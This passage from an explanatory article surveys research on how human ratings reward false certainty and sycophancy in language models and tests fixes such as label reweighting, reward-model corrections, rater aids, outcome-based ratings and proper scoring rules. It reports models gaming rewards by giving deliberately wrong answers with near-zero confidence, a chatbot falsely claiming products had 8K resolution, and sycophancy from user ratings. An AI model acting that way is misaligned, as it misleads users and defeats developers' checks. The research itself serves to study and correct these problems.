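Gani and colleagues studied open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 and scored their reasoning, not their final answers, which may be worded differently. Developers have since released stronger models than these and the four that Kalai's team tested, and the newer models may express confidence differently. Developers also appear to be paying attention to the problem. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so a model can score higher by declining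 to guess.

### Why a model's behaviour doesn't reveal its raters

Even a good measurement of confidence in the newest models would not identify its cause, because developers combine human ratings with automatic checks and with AI models that grade answers against written criteria. Outsiders can't tell how much the human ratings still matter. In May 2025, OpenAI said it also trained its models to imitate good answers written by people or existing models, and rewarded them for following its Model Spec, a document that sets out how they should behave.

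Each of these sources can affect how sure a model sounds. An AI grader may mark down uncertainty as much as a person does. Only one test in Kalai's survey gave some credit for expressing uncertainty, and it uses AI models to grade answers to real users' requests. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points out of 10 for an answer that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair answer with some problems, which may include factual errors. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly false answer.

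Raters can also affect a model that they never rated. If one company trains a model on human ratings and a second company trains its own model on the first model's answers, the second model may pick up the raters' preferences along with the facts. The second company's model could then reflect human ratings even if the company truthfully says it collected none.

A model's good behavior doesn't prove that its raters are unbiased. Before April 2025, OpenAI's primary reward signal was apparently limiting sycophancy that users' ratings would have encouraged. Someone testing the model then might have concluded that those ratings were harmless.

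Developers are best placed to measure how a particular set of ratings affects a model, since they can train the same model with and without those ratings. OpenAI says it often tests individual changes separately before combining them. If it kept the separate versions from the April update, it could test each for sycophancy and find out how much came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

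## Tests of ways to correct for biased ratings

A developer who suspects that ratings reward a confident tone can give questionable labels less weight, correct the reward model, ask raters a different question or train the model on something other than ratings. Researchers have tested all four approaches, but mostly on small models and sometimes with simulated raters.

### Giving suspect labels less weight

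Suppose 70% of raters favour false certainty and pick the worse headache answer 62% of the time, while the other 30% are unbiased and pick it 38% of the time. The worse answer then gets about 55% of the labels (0.7 × 0.62 + 0.3 × 0.38). If the developer counts each biased rater's label as 0.3 of a label, the worse answer's share falls to 48% and the better answer narrowly wins.

Giving unbiased raters more weight only partly corrects the bias, since even unbiased raters alone would give the worse answer 38% of the labels. It also works only if some raters are unbiased and the developer can identify them. If all the raters had the same bias, the worse answer would get 62% of the labels however the developer weighted them.

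Horter and colleagues don't need to find unbiased raters, because they use a language model to judge each label. The judge estimates the probability D that the answer the rater chose reflects a cognitive bias. Training then uses a separate β for each label, where β is the consistency of choices in the standard choice model:

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. In the larger of two experiments, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A label with D = 0.2 therefore had a β of almost 1, while one with D = 0.5 had a β of about 0.05 and almost no effect on the reward model.

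The researchers started from two sets of test questions, one with 205 items and one with about 30,000. Most of the biases were textbook examples, such as anchoring and the gambler's fallacy. They turned each question into a choice between the correct answer and the answer the bias would suggest. They then simulated biased raters, with no people involved, by marking the biased answer as preferred in three out of every four labels. The table shows how often the models gave the correct answer.

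| Model | Larger set | Smaller set |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% | About 41% |
| Trained with the same β for every label | About 2% | 9% to 10% |
| Trained with β adjusted for each label | 67.6% | 49.2% |

When β was the same for every label, the model almost never answered questions from the larger set correctly, even though a quarter of the labels favoured the correct answer. Adjusting β prevented this. On the smaller set, the model trained with adjusted β did better than the untrained model, but the difference could be due to chance because the test had only 21 questions.

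The adjustment worked only when the judge could recognise the bias. For the 21 types it identified more than 85% of the time, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four types where it did little better than guessing, the gain was at most one percentage point. The judge also got some types backwards, so the researchers used 20 examples with known answers for each type to decide when to reverse its judgements.

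These conditions were favourable because every question had a correct answer and the biases were well known. A judge as biased toward confident prose as the raters were would be little help with the headache answers.

A judge that did penalize false certainty could overturn a large majority. If votes for answer A counted 0.3 and votes for B counted 1, A would need more than 77% of the votes to win, even if it was the better answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism when a language model overrides the preferences people express.

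### Correcting the reward model

A developer can also correct the reward model's scores instead of the labels. The simplest way is to subtract points for one surface feature, such as length. But in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty made a small model more confident and less accurate.

The strongest penalty was 8 points per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), so leaving out a 12-token hedge reduced the penalty by about one point. As the penalty rose, average answer length fell from 204 tokens to 170, and the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Its accuracy fell from 56% to 41% on open-ended trivia questions but did not change on a multiple-choice test, so a developer who ran only the multiple-choice test would have missed the drop.

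Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, and trace it to the tendency of surface features to occur together.

They also proved that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can't show whether the correction worked, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set. Training changes which answers the model writes, and the test set may contain few answers like the new ones. The same corrected reward model can improve one language model and make another worse. To find out whether the correction worked, the developer has to train a model, or at least use the reward model to select answers, and then check the resulting answers for quality and other features such as confidence and sycophancy.

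None of the 30 published corrections surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution, though some may have worked. Studies of twelve of them reported better answers after training or selection, but didn't measure whether the answers had also changed in unwanted ways.

Lamparth and colleagues retested one published correction for length. On a set of general requests, it reduced the overall correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same request, the four strongest reward models now gave longer answers lower scores, and in three of them scores were more strongly linked to length than before the correction.

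#### Choosing the correction for each dataset

In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested a method that can correct for biases related to several features at once. The reward models they studied convert an answer into a long list of numbers, multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. BiasReducer changes only those weights.

The researchers used pairs of answers, such as an original and a longer or shorter rewrite, to find patterns in the numbers that correspond to features such as length, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. They then determined how far they could reduce each feature's influence without losing much accuracy on ordinary preference labels. For a new set of answers, the method selects the features that most affect the scores, without data on which answers people preferred.

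The table shows how often five reward models, on average, gave the higher score to the answer that each test counts as better.

| Test | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 73.9% |

The largest gain, 18 points, only brought the reward models up to chance. The researchers built that test from public votes in which style conflicts with the voters' preference, so style had been misleading the reward models badly. They also treated the voters' choices as the correct answers, so the gain means that the reward models agreed with voters more often. It doesn't correct any bias in the votes.

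Liu and colleagues also used one of the reward models, before and after correction, to train two small language models. An AI judge then rated the language models' answers.

| Model | Sycophancy: original vs corrected | Average words: original vs corrected | Quality out of 10: original vs corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.08 vs 0.04 | 331 vs 285 | 4.29 vs 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.11 vs 0.03 | 318 vs 291 | 4.02 vs 4.01 |

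These results are encouraging because they come from trained models and the shorter answers were not more sycophantic. But the judge did not rate confidence, which increased in Lamparth's experiment.

### Asking raters a different question

Asking raters to check facts as a separate task may not be enough to correct for the influence of a confident tone. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers only had to mark errors, yet they still reported the fewest factual errors in assertive answers. Raters may also need help with checking.

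In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested several kinds of help for raters. Online workers judged whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate, and their judgments were checked against those of high-quality raters. Working alone, people were right 75.1% of the time. An AI fact-checker that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least sure, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of the human raters.

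The researchers then gave nine groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output, while a tenth group worked alone. On the 280 difficult sentences, accuracy improved significantly only when raters saw the search results and word-for-word quotes from the sources, without the AI's reasoning or verdict. These raters were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for those working alone.

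Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right about 85% of the time when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, they did worse than people working alone, so they gained little overall. A developer who wants an independent check from raters should therefore show them the evidence but not the verdict.

Combining people and AI gave the best results. The researchers used the AI's verdict for sentences where its confidence was high, and a majority vote of raters who had evidence for the other sentences. With this method, 91.3% of the verdicts were right.

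#### Practice and time

In a later round with the same pool of workers, showing evidence no longer helped with the difficult sentences. People working alone were right 82.7% of the time across all the sentences. Showing workers the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate.

Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, but raters also worked more slowly. They judged about 13 sentences an hour across the later experiments, compared with about 25 in the first, so the extra time may explain some of the gain. The researchers did not randomly assign raters to practise or to take longer, so their data can't separate the two effects.

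#### When sources mislead

Raters can also reward the mere presence of sources. Users in the *Search Arena* study rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. In some of these cases, the model had cited a loosely related source or made a claim that strayed from its source. A quote next to the claim would make such a mismatch easier to notice than a link would.

*Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, supports using quotes. People followed wrong AI advice no more often when an explanation picked out relevant passages and related them to the verdict than when they got no explanation. But the researchers warn that selective quotes could be highly persuasive.

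The experiments show that people can check facts more accurately, but neither trained a model on the checked labels, so they don't show how much this would improve a chatbot. Fact-checking also covers only part of what a rater judges. It could catch an invented symptom in an answer about headaches, but it wouldn't help a developer decide how much comfort the answer should offer.

### Rating after the outcome

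In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether ratings improve when the rater knows what happened after the advice. They studied chatbots that help customers choose a product. For example, a customer who needs a television with 8K resolution might have to ask the chatbot which models have it.

The researchers trained one version of a chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the customer learned whether the purchase met the requirement. They then had 200 people each shop with one of the versions. The participants rated the chatbot before and after learning the outcome, and those who bought something could return it.

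| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit from the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit score was −1 for a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable product scored higher the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

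The two versions got almost the same ratings before people knew the outcome, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to choose the better one. In one example, a model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

People took part only in the final test. During training, a language model played the customer, supplied the ratings and simulated the outcomes. Liang and colleagues argue that even simulated outcomes can help, because they don't depend on what the chatbot claimed. A chatbot that exaggerates a television's resolution gains nothing if the simulated customer then finds out its true resolution.

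Shopping is an easy case because each customer had a specific requirement and soon learned whether the product met it. Patients may wait months for an outcome, and a bad outcome may not be the adviser's fault. In the trial by Tanco and colleagues, news of a bad outcome lowered ratings even for the less hopeful doctor.

Collecting ratings after the outcome is known also doesn't remove the appeal of false certainty. Answer A could still get the higher average rating unless the 15 in 100 headache users it misled marked it down severely.

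### Scoring stated confidence

A proper scoring rule sets the size of that penalty so that people get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, which forecasters use. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better.

For example, an adviser who believes a claim is 70% likely to be true expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if she says 70%. If she claims certainty, she expects no penalty 70% of the time and a penalty of 1 the other 30%, which averages 0.30. If she says 50%, her expected penalty is 0.25. In general, if she believes the probability is p and says q, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p.

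The penalty has to use the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, because the plain gap would reward exaggeration. Under the plain gap, a rater who is 70% sure would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for claiming certainty.

#### Training models with a scoring rule

A model trained only on the Brier score could cheat by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence, which earns a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding a point for a correct answer:

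reward = 1 if correct, 0 if wrong − (stated confidence − outcome)²

A model with a 70% chance of being right earns an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49 if it reports 70% confidence. When the reported confidence equals the probability p of being right, the expected reward is p², so the model gains by finding better answers as well as by stating its confidence accurately. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns nothing. A model with a 10% chance of being right earns an expected 0.01 if it reports 10% confidence and −0.8 if it reports 100%.

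The researchers trained one small model to answer questions from a set of paragraphs, some of which lacked the necessary information, and another to solve mathematics problems. For comparison, they also trained the same models with a reward for correctness alone. They measured calibration by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Test | Accuracy: correctness only vs with scoring rule | Calibration error: correctness only vs with scoring rule |
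|---|---|---|
| Questions about paragraphs | 63.0% vs 62.1% | 0.37 vs 0.03 |
| Six other tests, same models | 53.9% vs 56.2% | 0.46 vs 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% vs 72.7% | 0.26 vs 0.10 |

The scoring rule greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. It helped less on the six tests that differed from the training questions, where an average calibration gap of 21 percentage points remained. On such questions, the model could still assign high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

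Asking the model to reflect more reduced its calibration error much less than changing the reward did. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its error on the paragraph questions fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the scoring rule had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

#### Rules that a model can exploit

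Some proper scoring rules are unsafe to combine with a point for correctness. The logarithmic rule, for example, imposes an unlimited penalty for being wrong with complete certainty. A model with a 50% chance of being right averages a reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 if it gives its best answer and states 50% confidence. It would get a higher reward, close to 0, by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating almost no confidence in it.

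Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that models can learn to do this on real datasets, and worked out which rewards prevent it. Damani's reward prevents it, but would stop doing so if the developer gave the Brier penalty more weight than the point for correctness.

Some safe rewards penalize a model more for being 20 points overconfident than for being 20 points underconfident, and others do the reverse. In experiments, models tended to err in the direction that was penalized less. If other parts of training make a model sound too sure, a developer might choose a reward that penalizes overconfidence more.

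This approach is closely related to the tests Kalai and colleagues proposed, in which a model loses points for a wrong answer but not for declining to answer. The size of the penalty sets how confident a model should be before it answers. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averaged the rewards from such tests over many confidence thresholds. The result was again a point for correctness minus a Brier penalty. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

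The training data can still make a model too certain. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when a model tried each question several times, it often got every attempt right or every attempt wrong, so 61% of the candidate confidence levels for training were exactly 0% or 100%. The researchers rebalanced the examples to include more intermediate levels before training.

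#### Questions without a known answer

These methods require a way to check whether an answer was right, and Tan and colleagues explicitly assume that each question has a well-defined set of correct answers. A developer could score a stated 85% chance of tension headache once doctors had confirmed enough diagnoses, but no similar outcome shows whether a reply to a grieving pet owner was kind enough. The training also applies to a number that the model gives separately from its answer, so the wording of the answer may still sound too sure.

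Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tried to improve calibration without needing to know the correct answers. They first added random confidence scores to identical answers and found that reward models consistently rated an answer higher when its confidence score was higher, whether people had originally chosen or rejected it. They then retrained a reward model to favour high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. On school mathematics problems, a language model trained with this reward model had a calibration error 6.44 percentage points lower than one trained the usual way, and accuracy 2.73 points higher.

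That method relies on raters choosing the right answers. If they chose a false answer because it sounded confident, the correction would reward the model for being even more confident in it.

Using a proper scoring rule with raters' verdicts would cause a similar problem. Hosking's crowdworkers reported factual errors in only 2.2% of assertive answers, so a model scored against their verdicts would do best by stating about 98% confidence that such an answer had none. The researchers found errors in about 25% of these answers, so the model should have stated about 75%.
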